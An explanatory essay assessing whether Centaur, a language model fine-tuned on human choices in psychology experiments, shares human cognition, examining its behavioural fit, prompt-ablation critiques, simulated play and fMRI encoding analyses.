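# Whether human-like representations in language models fine-tuned on human behaviour show shared cognition

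## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. The experiments range from slot-machine games to memory tests. The team transcribed each one into plain text, so each participant's session is one long record of instructions, choices and outcomes.

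After this training, the model predicted the choices of new participants better than Llama did, and better than specialist psychological models in all but one experiment. The team then used the numbers that each model computes while processing a session to predict brain scans of people playing the same game. Centaur's numbers predicted the scans better than Llama's, although the training had included no brain data.

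Researchers disagree about what follows from this. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur was the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". Olivia Guest of Radboud University told the same newspaper that prediction was "a red herring", because the team had used no theory of cognition to build the model. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people are defending and attacking different claims, so it helps to define the terms first.

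### Hidden states, fine-tuning and brain scans

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Llama 3.1 70B does this with 80 layers. Each position has a vector of 8,192 numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token at that position. Each layer combines this vector with information from earlier positions and adds the result back to the vector. The vector's value at a given layer and position is called a hidden representation, or hidden state. The readout is the later computation that turns a hidden state into an answer.

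A hidden state can hold information that the readout never uses. Midway through a game, the hidden state might encode the last reward, the number of rounds so far and the wording of the instructions, while the model's next answer depends only on the reward. Finding information in a hidden state therefore doesn't show that the model uses it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a narrower dataset. Centaur's base model is Llama. Binz and colleagues left Llama's parameters frozen, trained a small set of added ones, and counted errors only on the tokens that recorded a human response. They therefore trained the model to give higher probability to what people did. Behavioural fit is how much probability the model gives to people's responses in new data. Researchers usually measure it by the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the negative natural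 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over choices. A lower NLL means a better fit. A model that gives each of two options a probability of one half has an NLL of 0.693.

The brain data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. These changes follow the activity of nearby neurons with a delay of several seconds. The scanner cannot resolve single neurons, and researchers often average the signal over a patch of brain, called a region of interest (ROI), so that one number represents the whole patch at one moment in the task.

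Researchers connect the two kinds of data with an encoding model, which *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* defines as one that predicts neural responses from a set of known features. In Centaur's case, the features are hidden states. Researchers fit a regression from the hidden states to the fMRI signal on some of the scans, then use it to predict the signal on the scans they held out. The brain-prediction score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals. Representational similarity is a broader term for how similarly two systems arrange the same inputs in their internal states, according to some stated measure.

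### Two wordings of the claim

In their abstract, Binz and colleagues write that "the model's internal representations become more aligned with human neural activity after fine-tuning". In their introduction, they say more loosely that the representations become "more human aligned".

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed critique so far. It introduces the model's representations as "increasingly aligned with human behavioural patterns during training", but returns to neural activity when it discusses the brain data. The two wordings differ in what the representations come to resemble (brain activity or behaviour) and in how the resemblance changes (a difference between before and after training, or a steady increase during it).

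The measurements support a description closer to the one in the abstract. The main comparison was between two models, Llama and Centaur. Fine-tuning was a single pass through the dataset, because longer training led to overfitting, and the Nature text describes no series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). The comparison therefore shows only the difference in alignment before and after fine-tuning. In between, alignment may have risen steadily, jumped early and stayed flat, or peaked and fallen back.

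The team used Centaur's hidden states only in the brain analyses. They measured its similarity to human behaviour from its outputs: the probabilities it gave to people's choices, the games it played when they fed its own answers back to it, and its results on CogBench, a battery of psychological tests for language models. CogBench yields ten behavioural metrics, and on a map drawn from them Centaur sits closer to people than Llama does. But these metrics are computed from the model's answers. To test the other wording, researchers would have to check, for instance, whether hidden states group the rounds of a game the way people's choices do, and repeat the check at several points in training.

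The difference matters somewhat because fine-tuning on choices directly pushes the model's outputs towards human choices. This comes close to training the hidden states to shift somewhat towards whatever predicts those choices. The training target doesn't include blood oxygen, so a better match with brain activity is the more surprising result and the one that needs explaining.

The stronger claim behind both wordings is cognitive alignment, meaning that the model and people share mechanisms, and not only outputs or correlations. Da Pelo and colleagues read the Centaur team as treating the model's success at reproducing behaviour as a sign of alignment with the mechanisms of human cognition. The published article is more guarded, calling Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition" but leaving its translation into a unified theory to future research. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr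 and colleagues, 2025), the team had claimed the first true unified model of human cognition in a 2024 preprint, and tempered this on publication. The press release from Helmholtz Munich, the lead authors' institute, kept the bolder tone with the title *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which reports on fourteen smaller models trained on the same kind of data, is more cautious. It proposes a "modest reading" under which such models are not theories of cognition at all, since they "commit to no mechanism".

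### The two-step task

A game called the two-step task turns up at nearly every stage of this dispute. Psych-101 contains it, the team tested Centaur on a new version of it, the main brain scans come from people playing it, and the critics used it in their own experiments. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the task to separate habit-like learning from planning in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). Their 17 participants chose between Tibetan characters for money. Psych-101 includes a later version with a story about spaceships, from experiments by Kool, Cushman and Gershman in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016).

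In the spaceship version, a player picks one of two ships, V or F, and lands on one of two planets, M or S. Each planet has two aliens. The player asks one of them for treasure and may or may not get it. Suppose ship V flies to planet S with probability 0.7 and to planet M with probability 0.3, and ship F does the reverse. These probabilities stay fixed, but each alien's chance of giving treasure changes over time. In the original design, that chance takes a small random step every round and stays between 0.25 and 0.75, so the player has to keep learning.

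In one round, the player boards ship V and lands on planet M, an unlikely destination for that ship. The player asks alien G and finds treasure. Which ship should the player board next?

A habit-like (model-free) learner keeps a running value for each action and raises it when reward follows. Boarding V ended in treasure, so V's value goes up. The rarity of the flight makes no difference, because this learner has no representation of where the ships usually go. A planner (model-based) credits the treasure to alien G on planet M, then works out which ship is more likely to get there. That is F, the ship the player did not take, so the same event makes the planner favour F more and the habit-like learner favour V more.

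The arithmetic is short. Let every value start at 0.5, and let a learner move halfway towards each new outcome, with a treasure counting as 1. Alien G's value rises to 0.75. In the simplest habit-like learner, where the final reward alone does the teaching, the value of V also rises to 0.75, and F stays at 0.5. The planner computes each ship's value from the flight probabilities and the best alien on each planet:

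value of V = 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.575

value of F = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675

A standard formula, the softmax, turns values into choice probabilities, with one parameter that sets how strongly choices favour the higher value. The table below shows how the learners behave when that parameter is 5, which is near the typical estimate for people in the 2011 study. The last row is a mixture of 61% habit-like and 39% planning, the proportions Daw and colleagues estimated for their median participant.

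| Learner | Value of V | Value of F | Probability of boarding V again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit-like | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Planner | 0.575 | 0.675 | 0.38 |
| Mixture | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

If the person switches to F, the habit-like model, which gave that choice a probability of 0.22, has an NLL of 1.50 on this round. The planner, which gave it 0.62, has an NLL of 0.47. Over a few hundred rounds such differences add up, and researchers can use a player's pattern of staying and switching to estimate which mixture of the two models describes that player best. Rounds with treasure after a common flight don't help much, because both learners then favour the same ship. Total winnings don't help much either, because planners earned no more than habit-like learners when Kool and colleagues simulated the game across a wide range of settings.

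Even that pattern can be interpreted in more than one way. When Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave people more detailed instructions in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, their choices looked almost entirely like planning. The study also showed that an apparent mixture of habit and planning can be misleading. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the researchers' own summary, suggests that some players may plan throughout but misunderstand how the game works. Researchers therefore infer "habit" and "planning" from choices, in people as much as in language models.

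### Four links from choices to cognition

Anyone who wants to get from Centaur's results to shared cognition has to make four inferences, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. From behavioural fit to brain-prediction scores. Centaur fits human choices better than Llama and also scores higher on the brain data. The inference is that learning to predict choices raised the score, and not some side effect of further training on long transcripts of experiments.

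2. From scores to similar representations. A higher score means that a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers tracks the fMRI signal more closely. The inference is that model and brain now arrange the situations in the task more alike, so that both, say, keep treasure after a rare flight apart from treasure after a common one.

3. From similar representations to the same computation. Suppose that both do draw that distinction. The inference is that they also put it to the same use, which would make it a shared mechanism: the same variables, combined by the same operations, producing the behaviour in both systems. For the planner above, the variables are flight probabilities and alien values and the operation is a weighted sum. A network could give the same answers from a stored rule, such as "change ships after treasure on the unlikely planet", without computing a value for either ship.

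4. From the same computation to shared cognition. Even a full match on one game would leave open how far the match extends, and whether the model meets the other conditions that a theory of human cognition sets. Da Pelo and colleagues propose several for this task, among them that the system update its values from feedback as it plays and hold only a few items in memory, as people do.

Binz and colleagues commit to the first two inferences when they write that fine-tuning on behavioural data "aligned [Centaur's] internal representations to human neural activity". They are more tentative about computation, suggesting that researchers probe Centaur's representations for hypotheses about how people process information and then test them in new experiments on people.

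Da Pelo and colleagues object mainly to any inference from matching results to matching processes. They call it the ascription fallacy, in which someone sees that a machine and a person produce the same output and then explains the machine's output with the theory that explains the person's. They extend the objection to the brain data, arguing that a model and a person given the same task, descriptions and response demands may show correlated internal states for that reason alone.

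## What a model learns when it is trained to predict human choices

Da Pelo and colleagues base part of their case on Centaur's training, which rewards agreement with people's recorded responses. They therefore find a close behavioural fit unsurprising and don't count it as evidence about mechanism. But a model can fit the responses well in several ways, from memorising transcripts to tracking the rewards in each game, and researchers have run a fair number of tests to find out which ones Centaur relies on.

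### The training procedure

Binz and colleagues used a technique called QLoRA (quantised low-rank adaptation), which makes it possible to adapt a very large model on a single graphics processor. "Quantised" means that they stored Llama's frozen parameters at reduced precision, in four bits each. The parameters they trained form a small correction, called an adapter, to every linear layer, meaning every step in which the model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. With the adapter, such a step becomes

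Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the input, with h numbers for each position in the text, and Y is the output, with o numbers for each position. W is the frozen h × o matrix, and α sets the strength of the correction. L₁ is h × 8 and L₂ is 8 × o, where 8 is the adapter's rank. The correction reduces the input at each position to eight numbers and computes its contribution to the output from only those eight.

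This greatly reduces the number of weights to train. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has about 67 million weights, while its adapter has about 131,000. In total, the adapters add 0.15% to the model's parameters. Centaur still contains all of Llama, plus a correction of eight dimensions at each matrix. A low rank limits how many dimensions a correction can act in, but not how large it can be, so it doesn't guarantee that Centaur's hidden states stay close to Llama's.

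The team trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and kept the other 10% for testing. One pass through the data took about five days. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, here the error on human responses. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, trained a related model with the same kind of loss and wrote it as

L(θ) = −Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_{i ∈ A(y)} log p_θ(yᵢ | x, y_{<i})

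Here x is the text the model receives in advance, such as the instructions, and y is the transcript of a session. A(y) is the set of positions in the transcript where the person's responses appear, and θ stands for the trainable parameters. y_{<i} is everything in the transcript before position i, including the same person's earlier choices and their outcomes. The model therefore learns to continue the record of one person's session, and most of the dispute over its behaviour stems from this.

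Psych-101 does not link data from the same person across experiments, so Asano and colleagues describe Centaur as learning the regularities of a population, without being trained to recognise how one individual behaves from task to task. Within a session, it can still pick up a person's habits from their earlier choices.

### New people, new stories, new games

For testing, the team averaged the NLL over all T responses:

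mean NLL = −(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(the person's choice at t)

The NLL is easier to read when converted to a probability, e^(−NLL), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to people's actual choices. A geometric mean multiplies the T values and takes the T-th root, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. The table gives the NLL for each test, with this probability in brackets.

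| Test | Centaur | Cognitive model | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (0.64) | 0.56 (0.57) | 0.58 (0.56) |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.61 (0.54) | 0.63 (0.53) |
| Three-armed bandit | 0.42 (0.66) | 0.98 (0.38) | 0.62 (0.54) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (0.19) | none | 1.92 (0.15) |

The magic-carpet data come from Hare and Feher da Silva's study, which replaced the spaceships with carpets. Psych-101 contains only the spaceship version of the story. Random guessing would give each choice a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.53 for Llama, 0.54 for the cognitive model and 0.60 for Centaur. Centaur is clearly ahead, but most of the uncertainty about any single choice remains.

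The three-armed bandit is a game of repeated choices between three options with unknown payoffs. Psych-101 has bandit games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The logical reasoning items resemble those in the American law school admission test. The Centaur team deliberately left such studies out of the training data, so Centaur's improvement over Llama on these items can't come from memorising the experiment.

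Researchers usually fit a cognitive model to each participant separately. Here the team fitted one set of parameters to everyone in the training data, and for each new game it reused the parameters from the most similar old game. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this procedure puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage in the comparison. This is clearest in the three-armed bandit, where the model with reused parameters gave people's choices a probability of 0.38, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess. The comparison with Llama doesn't have this problem, because both language models receive the same transcript.

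Other checks count against simple memorising. The Centaur team found no signs that Llama had memorised the experiments before fine-tuning. The team also tested versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for instruction-following, role-play or reasoning, and none predicted human choices better than plain Llama. Centaur fit the data better than Llama in all six further experiments from outside the training data, and the difference was significant in five.

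The later evidence is more mixed. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a successor dataset about 3.5 times as large. On Psych-201 tasks that were new to Centaur, fine-tuning improved the fit by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Asano and colleagues collected new data from 591 people and tested a Centaur model averaged over three training runs. It predicted choices in bandit games better than two untuned Qwen3 models (an NLL of 0.86, against 0.93 and 0.92), but did worse than both on choices that involved risk or delay (1.07, against 1.03 for each) and on tasks about categories and estimates.

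*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports a similar limit for its fourteen models. On Psych-101, all of them beat the best untuned model in the study, but only three beat it on eighteen experiments from outside the training data. The comparison is demanding because most of the fourteen were smaller than that untuned model. Still, training on human choices seems to help most in games that resemble the training games, such as bandits, which are common in Psych-101.

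In one experiment, participants had to predict moves in four economic games, made either by people or by an artificial agent with matched statistics. In the participant's role, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves and 35% of the artificial ones. People had shown the same asymmetry in the original study. Binz and colleagues take this to mean that Centaur fails at predicting non-human behaviour, as a model of people should. But Centaur's training data included this experiment, so it may have learned the asymmetry from the participants.

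The other result comes from the ten measures behind the CogBench map, which include learning rate, risk taking and the degree of planning in the two-step task. Centaur moved towards the human value on all ten, and the shift was statistically significant on five. The degree of planning showed by far the clearest shift, but Psych-101 includes the two-step task, so this measure was also close to the training data.

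### Response times

Binz and colleagues also tried to predict how long people take to respond. They relied on Hick's law, a regularity from the 1950s which links response time to uncertainty about the response. Entropy measures this uncertainty. For options with probabilities pᵢ, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

An even choice between two options has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice that people make nine times out of ten has an entropy of 0.33. The Centaur team fitted three regressions to nearly four million response times from Psych-101 experiments. Each predicted the logarithm of the response time from the logarithm of the entropy under one of the models. The regression with Centaur's entropies had a conditional R² of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the cognitive models and 0.75 for Llama.

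The regressions were mixed-effects models, which combine one general trend with separate adjustments for groups in the data, such as individual participants. Conditional R² is the share of the variance that the trend and the adjustments explain together. If one person usually answers in 400 milliseconds and another in 1,500, a separate baseline for each person accounts for that difference without using Centaur's uncertainty. The figure of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that Centaur's uncertainty explains 87% of the variation in response times. Marginal R², which counts only the general trend, would be a closer measure of that, but the article's main text gives only the conditional figure. The gap between Centaur and the others is more informative, provided that all three regressions had the same kind of adjustments.

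Treating response times as independent evidence is also a problem, because the team computed the entropies from the model's choice probabilities, which training had fitted to human choices. A model that better estimates how evenly people split on a question will also better estimate the entropy, and people tend to be slow on the questions that split them. So the good choice fit alone could explain the result. Centaur also has nothing that corresponds to hesitation, because it runs through the same 80 layers before every answer, easy or hard.

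### Altered prompts

All these tests left the transcripts intact. A transcript contains instructions, stimuli, outcomes and the person's earlier choices, and a good score doesn't show which of them the predictions depend on. Several groups have tried to find out by removing parts of the text.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) reports four experiments that separate the task description from the history of choices. Centaur outperformed the specialised cognitive models even when its input contained only earlier choices and no task description. In other tasks, it underperformed when Xie and Zhu removed the choice history instead. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from sequential dependencies (regularities in how one choice follows another), and that it may have learned a shortcut insensitive to the task.

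Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best and altered the prompt in three ways. The first version dropped the instructions but kept the running record of stimuli, choices and outcomes. The second kept only the choices. The third replaced the real instructions with a false instruction to always output the letter J, whatever else the text contained.

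Liu and Ding argued that if Centaur followed the tasks, its predictions should fall to chance in the first two versions, and it should answer J every time in the last. Instead, with choices alone, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. With missing or false instructions, it beat them on all four, and beat Llama on two. They infer that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

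Their data also limit this conclusion, because Centaur did significantly better on every task with the original prompt than with any of the altered ones. So some of its accuracy depends on the text they removed, although they suggest that the original prompts may simply have resembled the training data more.

Of the three alterations, the version with choices alone is the most informative, and its result was split. Removing the instructions shows less because the prompt still says how leafy a tree is, which garden it stands in and how many points the player got for planting it, and a reader could work out most of the task from that. The false instruction is hard to interpret because the transcript below it shows that the person did not press J every time, so a model predicting this person's next choice does best to disregard the instruction. A simulated participant should obey it, but the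 team trained Centaur as a predictor.

The widest test of this kind comes from *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, which covers 27 experiments and eight of its own models, though not Centaur itself. It measures how much of a model's advantage over chance survives an alteration:

R = (ln k − NLL with the altered prompt) / (ln k − NLL with the original prompt)

k is the number of response options, so a random guess has an NLL of ln k. R is 1 if the model loses no predictive performance and 0 if it drops to chance.

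| Prompt | What remains | R |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | Stimuli, outcomes, choices | 0.84 |
| Masked content | Choices, with phrases such as "some points" in place of real stimuli and outcomes | −0.12 |
| History only | Choices and the list of possible responses | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced predictive performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found, but masking what people saw and what they won eliminated nearly all of it. On this evidence, choice history alone does not explain how well such models predict. Xie and Zhu's result held on the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average across the larger set.

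However, the negative values show a weakness of the method. A model that got nothing useful from a prompt, and whose probabilities reflected that, would score 0. A score below 0 means that the models made confident wrong predictions, probably because their training data included no text of this kind. Part of the loss may therefore come from the masked prompts being unfamiliar rather than from the missing information. A fairer test would compare a model trained on histories alone with one trained on full transcripts.

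The same study shuffled the order of earlier trials. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, the trials are independent, and shuffling them hardly changed the models' predictions. In a task where people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, each offer depends on the previous answer, and the order did affect the predictions. A model that used trial order in the same way in every experiment would not show this difference.

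For two experiments, one on gambles and one on delayed rewards, the Centaur team estimated the noise ceiling, the best fit one can expect given the randomness in people's answers. Centaur substantially exceeded it. The team explained this by saying that Centaur picks up patterns across trials, which the standard estimate leaves out. When the team made Centaur predict each answer in isolation, it only matched the specialised cognitive models and reached about half of the estimated ceiling. In these two experiments, its lead over the cognitive models therefore came from the record of earlier trials, much as Xie and Zhu argue.

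### Centaur as a simulated participant

When researchers score a model's predictions, they give it a transcript of what the person actually did in earlier rounds, regardless of what the model predicted. In an open-loop simulation, the transcript contains the model's own answers instead, so the model has to produce a whole session by itself.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that repeats the last choice. If a player repeats their last choice in 90% of rounds, a rule that gives repetition a probability of 0.9 has an NLL of 0.33, less than half the chance level of 0.69. The rule does not use rewards. When it plays alone, it repeats one option for long stretches, however low the rewards.

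They then tested Centaur on three tasks. In the reversal task, one of two options gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds these odds swap. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner in this game better than Llama did. But when Centaur played the game itself, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched.

In the horizon task, people try out uncertain options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as the cognitive model did, but when it played the task itself, it didn't show this difference. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, requires players to discover an unstated sorting rule that changes from time to time. A specialised model did better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation on this test. Centaur often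 kept to an old rule after it had stopped working, or dropped a correct one.

The horizon result conflicts with the original article. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play this task on its own, and found that it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to reduce uncertainty about as much as people did. In the two-step task, they found that Centaur's simulated players ranged from pure habit to pure planning, as human players do. Part of the conflict may come from the choice of measure. Centaur could match people's average reward but respond differently to the number of rounds left, which the task is designed to measure. But the two groups also have an unresolved disagreement about exploration itself. The reversal result is limited too, because the choices Centaur had to predict came from a learning algorithm, not from people.

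Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nobody had severely tested Centaur and that nothing in it imposes even the most basic limits of human cognition. When they changed experiments in simple ways or gave it absurd instructions, its behaviour became highly implausible. It recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven, and they could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond in a reaction-time test.

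Centaur's digit recall follows from its architecture. A transformer can draw on any earlier token in its input, so it has much less trouble with a long list than a person does. If Centaur makes human-like memory errors in the experiments it was trained on, that is because the data contain such errors, not because it runs out of memory. Outside those experiments, nothing limits its recall to what people can manage. This is evidence against using Centaur as a general stand-in for people and against treating its human-like errors as signs of a human-like memory, though its correct predictions still stand.

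Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by publication. Two of the developers, Binz and Schulz, have since addressed a closely related issue. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) classes Centaur among "black-box foundation models" and presents an alternative called CORE, a small network built from established psychological principles such as learning from prediction errors and context-dependent forgetting. CORE predicted new choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with about 100,000 times fewer parameters. It was trained on Psych-201, so if the comparison used the original Centaur, some of CORE's advantage may come from its larger training dataset.

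Binz and Schulz call a good fit "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of cognition, which concedes much of what Namazova and colleagues had asked for. They therefore had CORE simulate the experiments on its own and checked whether its data showed the effects reported in the original studies. It reproduced 50 of the 67 effects, but one it missed was the sign of planning in Kool and colleagues' version of the two-step task. Neither group has yet published an equally broad test of Centaur, so the best evidence on its simulated behaviour still comes from a handful of tasks.

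### Shortcut or part of behaviour?

People repeat choices out of habit, settle into strategies and stay with options that have been rewarded. Their choices therefore depend on their earlier ones, though the critics treat reliance on choice history as a way around the task. A list of choices also gives some information about the rewards, since a player who has picked the same option ten times in a row has probably been winning with it. Cognitive models use choice history too. The habit-like learner in the two-step task, for example, requires a record of which ship the player boarded to update that ship's value.

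A player's earlier choices also help show what kind of player they are. In the two-step example, when a rare flight leads to treasure, the habit-like learner boards ship V again with probability 0.78 and the planner with probability 0.38. If half the players are of each kind, a model with one fixed set of parameters can do no better than predict the average, 0.58, which gives an expected NLL of 0.68 on such rounds. A model that has correctly inferred the player's kind from earlier rounds has an expected NLL of 0.60.

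The difference of 0.08 is close to Centaur's lead of 0.10 over the cognitive model on the magic-carpet task. The example shows that a model can gain a lead of this size without a better account of how people choose. It doesn't prove that Centaur gained its lead this way, especially as the two learners differ less on other rounds. Psychologists get the same benefit when they fit a model to each participant separately, which is an accepted practice.

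Reliance on history becomes a shortcut when the predictions stop responding to things that people respond to. Researchers can test for this by changing a single outcome in a transcript while keeping every choice the same. In the two-step example, the player could board V, make the rare flight and ask alien G exactly as before, but find no treasure. For the habit-like learner, the probability of boarding V again drops from 0.78 to 0.22. For the planner, it rises from 0.38 to 0.50, because the other alien on that planet is still worth visiting. A model that relies on choice history alone gives the same probability whether or not the player finds treasure. Unlike masking the outcomes, changing one also leaves the text as familiar to the model as it was before.

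## How the model's hidden states were compared with brain scans

The tests so far used only Centaur's answers. Binz and colleagues also tested whether its hidden states predicted brain activity better after fine-tuning than before. They ran one analysis on scans of people playing the two-step task and another on scans of people reading sentences.

Encoding models of this kind are common in research on language and the brain. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, for example, fits the regression on about 80% of the sentences that people read and tests it on the rest. The two-step analysis follows the same plan, but with moments in a game instead of sentences.

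### From scanning sessions to a score

The scans come from a 2023 study by Feher da Silva, Lombardi and colleagues, in which 94 people played the two-step task in a scanner. Each person made 300 choices, two per round. Some played the magic-carpet version and others an abstract version, neither of which is in Psych-101.

For this analysis, the team had Centaur process the transcript of each person's session rather than play the game itself. They recorded its hidden states three times per round, before each choice and after the feedback, which gave about 450 recordings per person. Each time, the model's input included what the person had chosen and won up to then.

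The team also needed a brain measurement for each of these moments. The blood response to one event is still under way when the next event begins, so the responses overlap. To separate them, the team fitted a linear model of the scanner signal for every single moment t, which in simplified form is

s(τ) = bₜhₜ(τ) + Σₖ cₖHₖ(τ) + Σⱼ dⱼmⱼ(τ) + noise

Here s(τ) is the signal at time τ, and hₜ is the expected blood response to event t alone. The three Hₖ are the expected responses to all the other first choices, second choices and feedback events, and the mⱼ are seven measures of head movement. The estimate bₜ shows how strongly that part of the brain responded to event t.

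The Centaur team then averaged these estimates within each region of interest. For the cortex, they used the Schaefer atlas, which divides it into 100 regions. Da Pelo and colleagues name the Harvard-Oxford atlas instead, but the Centaur team mention that atlas only for the accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain. They report a sample size of 11,374, which equals 94 × 121 and suggests that they used 121 regions per person, 100 in the cortex and 21 elsewhere.

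Each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, far more than there are moments in the training data. An unrestricted regression with that many predictors can fit its training data perfectly and still fail to predict new data. The team therefore applied principal component analysis, which replaces the original numbers with weighted sums of them, called components, ordered by how much they vary. They kept enough components to cover 95% of the variance.

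For each person and each region, a regression then predicts the brain response yₜ from the K components that remain:

ŷₜ = a + w₁z₁ₜ + … + w_K z_Kₜ

The team used a regularised regression, which discourages large weights. In ridge regression, the most common kind, the weights minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − ŷₜ)² + λ Σₖ wₖ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team fitted the weights on two scanning blocks and tested them on a third, choosing the penalty by a nested cross-validation so that the test data played no part in the choice. The brain-prediction score for one layer of one model is the average over all P people and R regions:

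score = (1/PR) Σₚ Σᵣ corr(yₚᵣ, ŷₚᵣ)

The correlation is calculated across the time points in the test block. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the signal, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

Testing on a separate block is a sensible precaution because neighbouring moments in a scan share slow drifts, so a regression can look better than it is if its test moments lie next to its training moments. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* argues that weak methods and overlooked confounds can produce misleading scores in this field, and a separate test block avoids at least one such problem.

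### Scores in the two-step task

Binz and colleagues compared four sources of predictors.

| Source | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Llama after fine-tuning on human choices | Highest score at every layer tested, with a peak of about 0.37 |
| Llama | The base model | Below Centaur at every layer tested (P ≤ 0.001) |
| Control | A transformer of the same design with random weights | Shown in the graph, not discussed in the text |
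| Cognitive model | A conventional model of the task | A "substantial drop" from Centaur |

The team present the scores in a graph and don't give values for individual layers in the text. Da Pelo and colleagues give the peak correlation as 0.37, which means that the predictions account for about 14% of the variance in the signal.

The graph also roughly shows how much fine-tuning added. Its vertical axis is labelled from 0.20 to 0.40, so Llama's curve appears to lie at about 0.20 or higher. If so, Llama reaches more than half of Centaur's best score without any training on Psych-101, and fine-tuning adds at most 0.17. The gain is probably much smaller, because Da Pelo and colleagues say the two curves converge in deeper layers. They argue that if fine-tuning makes only a marginal difference in the layers likely to hold more abstract representations, it is hard to claim that Centaur is substantially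 more aligned with the brain.

The "deeper" layers in that argument, where the curves converge, are around the middle of the network. The model has 80 layers, and the labels on the graph's horizontal axis run from 10 to 40. The graph doesn't seem to cover the later layers, where the model turns its hidden states into an answer and where training on choices might have the largest effect.

The P values also reveal little about the size of the gain. The team's tests treat each combination of a person and a brain region as one measurement, for a total of 11,374. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 across these measurements, an average difference of 0.0015 would reach P = 0.001 in a one-sided test. But regions in the same brain are not independent, since they share the same head movements and the same sequence of wins and losses. If the differences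 were perfectly correlated across all the regions in each person, the effective sample size would be 94, and the average difference would have to be about 0.016 to reach the same P value. The true threshold lies between these values. The tests support the conclusion that Centaur scores higher than Llama on these scans, but they would do so even if the advantage were very small.

The control matters for interpreting the level of the scores because even the network with random weights scores around 0.2 or more, judging by the graph's axis. A random network still turns different text into different hidden states, so a regression can use them to tell a choice from a feedback message, or treasure from no treasure. One regression covered all three kinds of moment, and many brain regions respond differently when a person presses a button than when they read a result, so telling these moments apart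 may be enough for a moderate score.

Binz and colleagues attribute the cognitive model's lower score to the "expressivity" of Centaur's representations, meaning how much they can encode. The conventional model of this task has little to offer a regression. In *Centaur*, the team's 2024 preprint, its probability of choosing ship i is

p(i) ∝ exp(β[mQ_plan(i) + (1 − m)Q_habit(i)])

where m is the share of planning and β sets how strongly choices follow the values. A further term, which the preprint leaves out of the equation, captures the tendency to repeat the last choice. With two ships and four aliens, the model tracks only eight values: a planning value and a habit value for each ship, and one value for each alien. None of these records whether the person is pressing a button or looking at the result. A model built to explain choices will therefore do badly in visual and motor regions,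 even if it describes the decision process correctly. A fairer comparison would add simple variables for the button press, the stage of the round and the outcome to the cognitive model's values, and then check how much Centaur still gains.

### Motor cortex and accumbens

The accuracy of Centaur's predictions varied across brain regions and was highest for the left motor cortex. This region controls the right hand, which people in the scanner used to respond. Binz and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be highest there because Centaur predicts people's choices well.

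The brain result in the motor cortex may partly repeat the behavioural one. Just before a choice, the hidden state contains the information from which the model computes its prediction. If different buttons produce different activity in the motor cortex, a model that better predicts the button will also better predict the activity. This would link behavioural fit to the brain-prediction score through the response itself, but it would be little evidence of how the person arrived at that response.

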